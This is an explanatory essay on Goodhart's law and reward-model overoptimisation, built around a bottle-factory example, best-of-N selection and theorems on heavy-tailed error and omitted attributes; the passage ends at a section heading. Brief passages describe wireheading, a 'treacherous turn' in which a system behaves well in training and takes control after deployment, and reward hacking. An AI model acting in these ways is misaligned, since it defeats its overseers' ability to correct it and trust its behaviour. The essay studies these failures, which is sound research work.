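# Why strong optimisation of an imperfect measure of value goes wrong, and how to confine it to where the measure can be trusted

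## What it means to optimise an imperfect measure of value

To optimise is to search a set of options for the one that scores highest on some measure. Many AI systems do this when they choose an action, and developers do it when they train those systems. The measure stands in for what people want but seldom matches it exactly. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. Writers on AI safety worry about a strong form of this effect. A measure can rank ordinary options well but extraordinary ones badly, and a hard search for high scores tends to find the extraordinary ones.

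In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically on a program for maximum productivity. The owner finds out half a year too late that the machines should have stopped, and he goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

Suppose the factory's controller can change shift lengths, furnace settings and orders of sand, and scores each plan by the number of bottles it yields in a month. That number is the *proxy objective*, the measure of value that the system optimises. The owner wants a healthy business, and a plan's *true value* is how good it is by the owner's own considered standard. For years the factory has made between 80,000 and 100,000 bottles a month and sold them all, and the accounts show that more bottles meant more profit within that range. Plans of this familiar kind make up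 the *supported region*, the set of options on which people have checked the proxy against true value well enough to rely on it. A plan for 400,000 bottles lies outside this region, and the accounts contain no evidence for or against the bottle count as a measure of value at that level.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system selects for high proxy scores. A controller that repeats the best of the last ten monthly plans applies very little, and it stays among plans the owner knows. A controller that uses the same measure to choose among ten million combinations applies a great deal, and it ruins the owner by picking one that mortgages the building to pay for sand.

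### The same parts in a language model

Much of the experimental work on this problem uses language models, which can be described as policies. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. Developers start with a *base policy*, a familiar policy such as the model before reinforcement learning, and try to improve on it.

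Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices by giving each response a single score. They then adjust the policy over many rounds so that it produces responses with higher scores. The reward model corresponds to the bottle count. Its supported region lies somewhere around the responses that people compared, but the edge of that region is much harder to define than a range of monthly output.

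*Best-of-N selection* optimises for the reward model's score without training the policy further. The system draws N responses from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and outputs the highest-scoring one. At N = 1 this is the same as sampling from the base policy, and a larger N means stronger optimisation.

Comparing a model after reinforcement learning with best-of-N requires a common scale, and researchers mostly use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π, a base policy π₀ and a prompt x, it is

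D(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ], with the responses y drawn from π.

To calculate the KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy, we sample responses from the new policy, work out how many times likelier each one is under the new policy than under the base policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the base policy rarely gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

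Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that best-of-N selection has a divergence of at most log N − (N−1)/N. At N = 100 that is about 3.6 nats. Since e to the power 3.6 is about 37, the selected responses are, on a geometric average, at most about 37 times as likely as they were before selection. The bound rises slowly with N, reaching only 8.2 nats at ten thousand draws, so a lot of search can produce a divergence of only a few nats.

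Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a toy model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is approximately correct when the base policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in N draws, as is expected for long answers.

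The scale measures only distance from the base policy. A policy can move fairly far from its base while staying among responses that people have checked, or leave them after moving a short way.

### Where the idea comes from

Wiener was writing about existing machines, such as the checkers programs of the late 1950s, which could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction. His main worry was speed, because operators who cannot keep up with a machine may not know when to turn it off. He concluded that they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

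His gravest example was a machine that learns to conduct a push-button war. Its programmers could not train it on real wars, because enough wars to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change in the meantime. They would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points while losing everything the country cared about, including national survival. The measure in this example is imperfect, and no one can safely check it on the cases that matter most.

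Economists came to the idea from monetary policy. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, examined Britain's unhappy experience with the system of monetary control it had adopted in 1971. It is the source of the remark that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own later recollection, central banks had targeted the monetary aggregates with the steadiest relationship to national income, and the relationship seemed to break down worst for those aggregates. The post also calls the law a throwaway line based on limited observation. The popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

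In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this worry to machines far more capable than their makers. He described "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that its programmers would reject. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) cites the same book for two related failures. In wireheading, a system seizes control of its reward signal because that scores better than doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves as intended during training and takes control after deployment. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that his own field is mistaken to build machines that pursue a fixed objective at all, and that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want.

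### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of the things people call "Goodhart's law". In its basic model, a decision-maker has a goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts the options whose M is above some threshold. Raising the threshold raises the optimisation pressure.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, the options with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a lucky error, so their true value falls short of their score. If the factory's owner expands whichever of its twenty production lines had the best count last week, that line is probably good, but it probably also got lucky that week. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact metric. With normally distributed noise it is fairly harmless, since the top-scoring line is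 still the best bet, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors with thick enough tails can reverse this.

Statistical methods can sometimes correct a measure's error. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a true value with a variance of 1 and a measure that is off by exactly 10, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Nearly every reading then falls close to +10 or −10, and an observer who knows how the error works can subtract it almost completely. This correction requires that knowledge and a calculation that is often infeasible for realistic problems.

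*Causal* failure happens when an intervention breaks the link that made the measure informative. For example, a planner with an accurate map of wind speeds builds so many windmills in one area that they change the wind there, and the map no longer applies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example for reward models. Suppose informative answers tend to be both better and longer. A reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting answers by its scores yields longer answers that are no better.

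*Adversarial* failure requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and India ended up with more of them than before. An adversary can also arise inside an AI system. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some candidates that themselves carry out adversarial strategies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out of its 2022 experiments on the ground that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that its results might not apply to models that could.

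*Extremal* failure occurs when very high scores arise in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. One is that the measure may be too simple. For example, an analyst might fit a low-order polynomial to data from a narrow range, where the higher-order terms are too small to notice. Selecting for high scores then leads to regions where those terms dominate. The other is that the world may work differently past some point. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above the speeds it was designed for, so its readings no longer relate to storm damage as they did at lower speeds.

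Wiener's checkers programs failed in a similar way. They weighted pieces and positions the same way throughout a game, which worked well until the board was nearly empty, when their play became clumsy. The programs reached the endgame through ordinary play rather than by selecting for extreme scores, so this is an example of using a valuation outside its proper range, but not a full case of extremal failure.

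The extremal mechanism matters most in deciding how hard a system may safely optimise, partly because it can take hold without warning. Demski and Garrabrant observe that weak optimisation may show no sign of the proxy breaking down, while stronger optimisation moves the system into a very different domain. The factory owner who tests the controller at 90,000, 95,000 and 100,000 bottles sees no problem in any of the three tests. Regressional error, by contrast, is visible in ordinary data.

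With this mechanism, the measure works in one region and fails in another, so keeping the search inside the good region is a possible cure. This idea is behind proposals such as the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options. Confinement helps less against plain noise, which is present everywhere.

The categories also overlap. An adversary can cause harm by steering a decision-maker towards extreme cases. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that wireheading may be extremal, because typical actions leave the reward signal alone while actions with extraordinary scores tend to involve seizing control of it. They accept that one could equally call it causal. As a rough rule, they expect regressional failure to appear first as optimisation gets stronger, then causal, extremal and adversarial failure in that order, so avoiding one kind is no evidence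 that a system will avoid the next.

A probability distribution that properly accounted for everything that might go wrong would in principle prevent extremal failure, because suspicious options would score lower. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone could trust such a distribution here, because it would be used to evaluate proposals that a search had already optimised to look good by that same distribution. Human judgement would not be reliable under those conditions either.

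### The argument in five premises

Put together, these pieces give an argument that strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy is dangerous.

1. The proxy is imperfect: for some options, its score differs from true value.
2. Its designers have checked it only on a limited range of options.
3. A strong optimiser searches beyond that range.
4. Among the options it finds there, the top scores come disproportionately from errors in the proxy.
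5. Some of those errors are severe, so that an option with an excellent score is one its designers would judge disastrous.

Therefore, under enough optimisation pressure, a system will tend to select options that score very well and are very bad.

Premise 1 is easy to satisfy, since a single mismatch anywhere is enough. Premise 2 adds that the designers do not know where all the mismatches are. The bottle count satisfies both premises, and the factory ran profitably for years while using it.

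Premise 3 is about the optimiser rather than the measure. It is true of a controller that can invent new plans and has no instruction to stay close to old ones, but false of one that chooses among ten old plans. Premise 4 is a statistical claim about selection. A plan can reach the top of the ranking because it is superb or because the proxy overrates it, and the premise is that overrating becomes the more common explanation once the search has left the range where anyone checked. This does not follow from premises 1 to 3, because a proxy could be wrong outside the supported region mostly by scoring good options too low. The designers would then miss some opportunities but suffer no other harm from its errors.

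Without premise 5, we could conclude only that the system will disappoint us by picking an option that looked brilliant but turns out mediocre. For an outcome as bad as bankruptcy, or Wiener's war won on points, some unfamiliar options must be far worse than anything in the supported region, and some of those must score near the top on the proxy.

The argument does not assume malice or malfunction. The bottle factory does what its program specifies, and adversaries would make the problem worse. The argument also sets no level of intelligence at which the trouble begins, because the trouble depends on how far the search reaches relative to the range of options that were checked. Attempts to confine optimisation mostly target premise 3, by keeping the search near familiar options, or premise 4, by lowering the score of any option whose value is uncertain.

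## How a wider search picks out the objective's mistakes

Premise 4 of the argument was that once a search goes beyond the range people have checked, its top-scoring options rank highly mostly because of errors in the proxy. A mild form of this effect appears whenever someone chooses by estimates, even from a short list.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered an analyst who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the pick will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. They called this the optimiser's curse and suggested that it may help explain why decision-makers grow sceptical of analysts.

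The alternative with the highest estimate wins, so its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best alternative. Because the estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the truly best alternative equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the winner's. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors in the estimates can ever change which alternative wins.

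If three alternatives are all worth exactly zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. Real differences between the alternatives reduce it. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best alternative has the highest estimate 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one because of an error in its simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure to 0.54.

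The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when everything is normally distributed. Let an option's score M be its true value G plus an error ξ, where G and ξ are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. Suppose an option has a score of 4. G and ξ play identical parts in the sum, so each contributes half of it on average, and the option is worth 2. If the variances differ, the general formula is

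E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

With an error variance of 4, for example, a score of 4 means an average value of only 0.8.

A wider search increases the disappointment, which is the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value. The highest-scoring of 100 such options has an average score of 3.5 and an average value of 1.8. With 10,000 options, the average score is 5.4 and the average value is 2.7. The gap grows from 1.8 to 2.7, but the true value also grows by half, so the wider search still finds a better option on average. The optimiser's curse is therefore no reason by itself to search less.

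### A rare mistake that becomes a common choice

The result changes if the proxy is exactly right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Suppose 999 options in 1,000 have a score equal to their true value, which follows a standard normal distribution. The remaining 1 in 1,000 are faulty options that score 100 but are worth −10. A single draw from this base distribution is nearly harmless, since the faulty options lower its expected value by only 0.01.

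Now apply best-of-N selection. A faulty option always outscores the correct ones, for practical purposes, so the outcome depends on whether the N draws include any faulty option at all. The chance that they include none is 0.999 to the power N. In that case the system returns the best of N correctly scored options, whose average value we can call e(N). Otherwise it returns an option worth −10. The expected true value is therefore

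0.999^N · e(N) − 10 · (1 − 0.999^N).

At N = 100, the chance of no faulty option is 0.905 and e(N) is 2.51. The first term is 0.905 × 2.51 = 2.27 and the second is 10 × 0.095 = 0.95, which leaves 1.3. The same calculation for other values of N gives:

| N | Chance of no faulty option | Average value of the best of N correct options | Average score of the chosen option | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
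| 10 | 0.990 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.970 | 2.04 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 2.51 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 0.741 | 2.88 | 28.1 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 3.24 | 64.4 | −5.1 |

Expected true value peaks at about N = 35. Beyond that point the system is in *overoptimisation*, where raising the proxy score further lowers true value. Expected true value falls from its peak to −5.1 over a small increase in KL divergence, from 2.6 nats at N = 35 to 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 by the usual formula, log N − (N−1)/N.

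The proxy is no worse at N = 1,000 than at N = 10. Faulty options are still 1 in 1,000 of those the system draws, but they now make up 63% of those it chooses. Best-of-N selection can multiply the frequency of any kind of option by at most N, and here it multiplies the frequency of faulty options by about 630.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this. A developer who checks 100 random options against true value has a 90% chance of finding no faulty one, and would then see a perfect correlation between score and value. The developer would need to check about 3,000 options for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. Watching the system's choices is not much better, because nine out of ten selections at N = 100 return a good option, and the typical result is better than at N = 30 even though the expected result is worse.

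Lowering the faulty options' score from 100 to 6 would reduce the chosen option's average score but barely change its expected true value, because correctly scored options almost never reach 6 in a thousand draws. A score of 3 would be different, because about 1 correct option in 740 exceeds it. The faulty options' chance of winning would rise to about a fifth near N = 550, then fall to about one in a thousand at N = 5,000 as the wider search found correct options that scored higher. The direction of the mistake matters just as much. If the faulty options scored −100 and were worth 10, the system would never choose them and would lose only the chance of a rare success.

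### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

The faulty options did their damage because their errors reached further than the true value of any good option. To generalise this, suppose again that M = G + ξ, with the error independent of true value, and keep only the options with scores above a bar m. An option of true value g clears the bar if its error exceeds m − g. Among the survivors, the share of options with value g is therefore proportional to

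(original share of value g) × P(ξ > m − g).

Raising the bar helps only if it continues to favour high g over low g. How strongly it does so depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

Suppose true value g is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best options have g = 1 and the worst have g = 0. If the error is normal, the best options' advantage in clearing the bar grows without limit as the bar rises, because the worst need an error larger by 1, and such errors become far rarer by comparison. If the error is exponential, the advantage is the same at every height. If the error follows a power law, with density proportional to x^−β for an error of size x, the advantage shrinks as the bar rises, because the larger error the worst options need becomes almost as likely as the smaller one the best need. For β = 3.5, the best options are 5.7 times as likely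 as the worst to clear a bar of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely at a bar of 10 and 1.03 times at 100.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove theorems about this dependence on the tail. When value and error are both normal, the correlation between score and value among the top options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly, and true value continues to rise with further selection. When value is bounded and the error is exponential, true value instead reaches a plateau, which is lower when the average error is larger. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.1 gives a plateau of 0.90, while an average error of 1 gives 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 of a random draw.

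Power-law error is an example of *heavy-tailed error*, whose extreme values are rare but far more common than an exponential tail would allow. If the goal is bounded, the true value of the selected options rises at first as the search widens, then falls back to the average of a random draw. In this harmful case, score and value become negatively correlated among the top options. A less valuable option needs a larger error to pass a high score threshold, and a power-law error that is large enough tends to exceed the minimum needed by an amount proportional to that minimum. Among the options that pass, the less valuable ones therefore tend to have the highest scores.

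El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the power-law case. If the overall correlation between score and value is ρ, the fraction of options kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that a high correlation gives little assurance if the errors have a heavy tail.

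True value can have a heavy tail too, since a few inventions are worth thousands of ordinary ones. If both tails follow power laws, the effect of stricter selection depends on which is thicker. When true value has the thicker tail, the top scores come mostly from exceptionally valuable options, and the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. The correlation between the proxy and true value eventually turns negative if the error has the thicker tail, though perhaps only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, the harmful effect appeared only once selection was as strict as 1 option in about 4 million, so a test at 1 in 100,000 would have given no warning of it.

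Their analysis failed for log-normal error, which is also heavy-tailed. In their numerical results, true value rose, fell and then rose to a new high, but they warn that these computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it cannot last. With log-normal error, as with a power law, the best options lose their advantage in clearing the bar as the bar goes up, so true value must eventually return to the average of a random draw.

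### When the error depends on the value

In all these results, selection can waste effort but cannot push the average true value below that of a random draw, because when the error is independent of true value, a better option is always at least as likely to clear the bar as a worse one. Suppose we change the earlier example so that the proxy adds 100 points to 1 option in 1,000 at random, regardless of its true value. Expected true value at N = 1,000 is then about 1.4 instead of −5.1. The original example ended in disaster because the faulty options were also bad. A heavy tail is therefore not enough to support premise 5, which says that some top-scoring options are disastrous. Large errors must also fall on bad options in particular.

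El-Mhamdi and Hoang also proved that such a link between error and true value can make expected true value fall without limit as selection gets stricter. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so checking either quantity would not reveal the link. The only difference is a slight one in the tails, where the density of large errors falls roughly as x^−5 for the best options and approaches x^−4 for the worst.

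Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, went on to study dependence in two specific models. In the first, value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high bar m, the average true value of the options above it is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the factor is the familiar one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume true value varies more than the error does, which guarantees the factor is positive. They call the outcome "benign" because true value rises without limit even though its correlation with the score fades among the top options.

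Without that assumption the factor can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and an option with a score of 4 is worth −1 on average. But that proxy would also be negatively correlated with true value among ordinary options, so anyone who checked the data would reject it. The jointly normal model relates expected value to the score by the same straight line at every score, so it cannot describe a proxy that is good on familiar options and bad on extreme ones. Its reassuring results therefore do not rule out extremal failure.

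Their second model combines an exponentially distributed true value, with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, with a power-law error that tends to be largest where true value is smallest. Selecting hard for a high score then drives true value towards 0. If the smallest possible error is 1 and its density falls as x^−3, the options that score above 30 are worth about 0.001 on average. True value falls faster in this model when the error has a thinner tail, because an error of a given size is then stronger evidence that the option is nearly worthless. The thickness of the tail is therefore not enough on its own to judge the danger.

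Both of these models of harmful selection are artificial examples, chosen because they can be solved. They prove that selection can be ruinous even when the average error is modest, but not that this is common. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often heavy tails occur in applications, and researchers have begun to measure this in trained reward models. Majka and El-Mhamdi also cite a proof by Kwa and colleagues that, with a heavy-tailed reward, a penalty on KL divergence does not necessarily prevent the failure.

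El-Mhamdi and Hoang do offer one simulation in which the link arises from an ordinary modelling mistake. A recommender system repeatedly asks a user whether they want more or less of some quality, and adjusts what it shows them after each answer. The user's tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates how quickly this happens. Score and true value had a correlation of 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. Out of 100,000 candidates, the one with the highest score (61,099) had a true value of only 986, while the best candidate had a true value of 56,539. They say the model is too simple to be compelling evidence about practice. It does suggest a reason to expect trouble from systems that change their own surroundings, because feedback between a system and its users can produce heavy-tailed errors.

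### Can a Bayesian correct the scores?

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy for the optimiser's curse. Before seeing any scores, the decision-maker chooses a prior probability distribution over true values and errors. The decision-maker then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value given its score, and ranks the options by those expected values. If true values and errors are independent and standard normal, this means halving every score. An option with a score of 4 gets a corrected value of 2, which matches the average true value of options with that score, so the decision-maker is no longer disappointed on average.

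Halving every score does not change which option comes first, so the decision-maker makes the same choice but expects less from it. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose option A has a score of 4 with an error variance of 1, and option B has a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected values are 2 for A and 2.4 for B, so B now ranks first.

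In the 1-in-1,000 example, a prior that includes the faulty options solves the problem completely. A Bayesian who knows that a score of 100 means a value of −10 never chooses such an option, and the expected true value at N = 1,000 is 3.2. A Bayesian who assumes normal errors everywhere would halve every score, turning 100 into 50, so the faulty option would still win and the expected true value would still be −5.1.

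Between these extremes, the outcome again depends on the relative weight of two tails, but here the prior sets both the probability of extreme mistakes and the probability of genuine successes. Suppose a Bayesian believes that an option with a score of 100 is either a mistake worth −10 or a genuine success worth 100. To reject it in favour of an ordinary option worth 3.2, they must be at least 88% sure that it is a mistake. If they think such mistakes occur in 1 option in 1,000 and genuine successes in 1 in 10,000, its expected value is zero and they reject it. If they think both occur in 1 in 1,000, its expected value is 45 and they accept it.

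A hierarchical Bayesian model uses the set of options itself to estimate how widely true values are spread, so the prior does not rely on the analyst's guess. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. It works well for errors that appear in ordinary data. But it cannot estimate how common a mistake is when the data contain no examples of it, and a sample of 100 options will probably contain none of the faulty ones.

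Knowing only that the proxy may be wrong does not help either. Suppose a designer considers an error of any given size equally likely in either direction for every option. The errors then cancel on average, so each option's expected value equals its score, and the Bayesian still maximises the proxy. To change the choice, the prior has to include some reason to think that the highest scores are too high.

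Writers on AI safety disagree about how much to expect from such priors. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that introduced many of them to the problem, recommended the Bayesian remedy. Stuart Armstrong (2019) went further in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, arguing that if we properly account for all our uncertainty about what we value, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

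It is widely accepted that an ideal agent, whose beliefs captured all the available information about its goals, could do no better than to maximise expected value. The *AISC team report* (2023), on Bayes and softer forms of optimisation, agrees but denies that real agents can have such beliefs. Priors are hard to specify, and the calculations are often infeasible. The best-scoring actions also usually lie outside the region where designers have data, so the agent has to rely almost entirely on its prior about the proxy's reliability.

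*Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* withdraws Demski's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least regressional failure, the kind caused by noise. A Bayesian's estimates cannot be predictably wrong according to its own prior, but if that prior is mistaken, they can remain too high in case after case. Demski prefers to require *calibration*, which means that no systematic adjustment of the estimates according to their size would improve them. A learner that keeps comparing its estimates with outcomes can become calibrated on common cases, but it sees too few outcomes at extreme scores to become calibrated there, so extremal failure remains.

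Demski's deeper objection concerns *realisability*, the assumption that at least one hypothesis in the prior is true. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. A system uncertain about human values might assign probabilities to a thousand candidate objectives that are all slightly wrong. Their average would also be slightly wrong, and Demski sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimisation. In the comments, Armstrong agreed that realisability is necessary. He hoped to secure it by defining the right objective as whatever a specified process would construct from human preferences, which would guarantee that it is among the candidates. Demski doubted that people have an exact objective for such a process to find.

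Even including the true objective among the candidates may not be enough. Suppose a system weighs ten candidate objectives, each with a probability of 10% and each rating plans from 0 to 1. One plan gets 0.8 from every candidate. Another gets 1 from nine candidates and 0 from the tenth, the true one. The expected scores are 0.8 and 0.9, so the system picks the second plan, which is worthless by the true objective. Demski calculates that, in the worst case, the true objective is guaranteed any consideration only if its probability is above one half. He expects real cases to be milder, because plausible candidates will tend to agree with one another.

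Sacrificing one candidate objective can be the best policy, depending on how value grows with output. Suppose the bottle factory can make green or brown glass, the owner can sell only one colour, and the controller assigns a 50.1% probability to that colour being green. If profit is proportional to output, making only green is best, with an expected 0.501 of the maximum profit against 0.5 for an even split. If value instead grows with the square root of output, an even split achieves 0.71 of the maximum whichever colour is right. Making only green still has an expected 0.501, so maximising the likelier objective is then a poor choice.

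Armstrong used this difference to answer the calculation about one half, which he said holds only if value is roughly linear in resources. If lacking any one essential thing would badly harm people, the second plan scores far below zero on the true objective. If that score is −20, the plan's expected score falls from 0.9 to −1.1, and the system chooses the safe plan even though it gives the true objective a probability of only 10%. The correction now works because the prior includes both the size and the probability of the possible loss, but it does not protect anything essential that all the candidate objectives omit.

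## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Optimising an objective that leaves out something people need can be ruinous, even if everything the objective includes is measured perfectly. The things it includes and the things it leaves out often need the same money, time or space, so a system can raise its score by taking those resources away from whatever was left out.

### Ten workers and two jobs

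Suppose the bottle factory has ten workers, and the controller divides their time between making bottles (x₁) and maintaining the furnaces (x₂). True value is ln x₁ + ln x₂, so the owner needs some of each and both have diminishing returns. The proxy counts only x₁. The factory starts with two workers making bottles and eight maintaining the furnaces.

| Workers on bottles (the proxy) | Workers on maintenance | True value |
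|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

At the start, moving labour to bottles gains value at a rate of 1/2 per worker and loses it at a rate of 1/8. With up to five workers on bottles, the proxy ranks every plan correctly. Beyond five, each transfer loses more value than it gains. With eight workers on bottles, the factory is worth the same as at the start, and moving the last fraction of a worker causes most of the damage.

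Searching widely does the same harm as searching gradually. With best-of-N selection among random splits, expected true value is 2.6 for one draw, 1.6 for ten and −0.6 for a hundred. In the earlier examples, selection was disastrous only when large errors fell specifically on bad options. Competition for resources is enough to create that link, because the plans with the highest bottle counts are the ones that have taken resources away from maintenance.

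### The theorem and its conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better but uses up resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy increases with each attribute it counts but omits at least one. The system changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

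If the optimisation converges, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective counts, and get a higher score. This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

The main theorem assumes that, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, for any u, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy leaves true value at or below u if the minimum possible level of an omitted attribute is low enough. A guarantee this general requires the assumption, because without it some incomplete proxies can be optimised forever while true value keeps returning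 to an acceptable level.

The factory illustrates the proof if we measure each attribute by the logarithm of its labour. For u = 2, a split worth at least 2 can have at most 9.2 workers making bottles. Any plan with a higher score is therefore worth less than 2, and a controller that maximises bottles will assign more than 9.2 workers to them unless something stops it. The same reasoning works for u = −10 or u = −1,000.

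The loss becomes a catastrophe because the floor is low. If a safety law required at least three workers on maintenance, the controller would stop at seven and three, worth 3.0, and the factory would be better off than at the start. With a minimum of two it would break even, and with a minimum of one its value would fall to 2.2. Compactness matters because it prevents gains in one attribute from making up for losses in another without limit. If true value were x₁ + x₂, every transfer would leave the total at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns or rising costs are enough to guarantee compactness under some technical assumptions, chiefly that value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute.

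Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As it is optimised, true value rises at first and then drops below its starting level. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy counts. The loss is limited in this example because negative amounts have positive squares, which also count towards the 100. The omitted attributes therefore stop at zero, and the final total is 14.1, against 20 for an even split.

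The economists Holmström and Milgrom described a version of this effect in 1991. They showed that people paid for several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI systems trained with reward models, and argues that the distortion is a structural consequence of measuring only a few of the many dimensions of quality.

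### When the omitted things survive

The theorem assumes that every attribute uses up resources that the others could have had. This assumption fails for goods that are complements in production. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as complements when effort on one lowers the marginal cost of the other, and as substitutes when it raises that cost. If well-kept furnaces make more bottles, the controller has a reason to maintain them even though its objective leaves out maintenance. If output is the square root of x₁ · x₂, an even split produces the most bottles and is also the best plan for the owner.

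This protection holds only to the extent that maintenance raises the count. If output is x₁ to the power 0.9 times x₂ to the power 0.1, the controller assigns nine workers to x₁ and one to x₂, and true value is 2.2 again. If the proxy covers a single month, the controller also gains nothing from maintenance that pays off in the next.

Omitting a good does more harm when the two goods are complements in consumption, meaning that people need both together, as with left and right shoes. Suppose the two jobs are worth only as much as the scarcer of their outputs. Shifting labour from an even split to 9.99 workers on bottles then reduces true value from 5 to 0.01.

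Satiable wants can help in two ways. First, if the owner asks for the output of six workers and gives no credit for more, the controller has no reason to move a seventh to bottles, and the factory can stay at 3.2. This does not guarantee that anyone looks after the furnaces, because the capped proxy gives the same score to a plan that leaves the other four workers idle. Second, the want that the objective omits may also be limited. If losing all maintenance would leave the owner only slightly worse off, the low-floor condition fails and the result is only a nuisance.

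Some omitted features, such as the colour of the factory gate, take no resources to keep. A maximiser gains nothing by either changing or preserving them, so they may still change as a side effect. A full maximiser would give up even features that take very few resources to keep. If a unit of maintenance took only a thousandth of a worker, the maximiser would still give up ten units to raise the bottle count by 0.1%. A weaker optimiser might never pursue such a small gain, so these features may be safe until optimisation is nearly complete.

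The theorem also assumes a fixed resource limit. A system that greatly expands that limit may leave people better off even while it neglects something they value. With a hundred workers, putting 99 on bottles and one on maintenance gives a true value of 4.6, more than the best split of ten workers. But if the system then cuts maintenance to a hundredth of a worker, true value falls to zero.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

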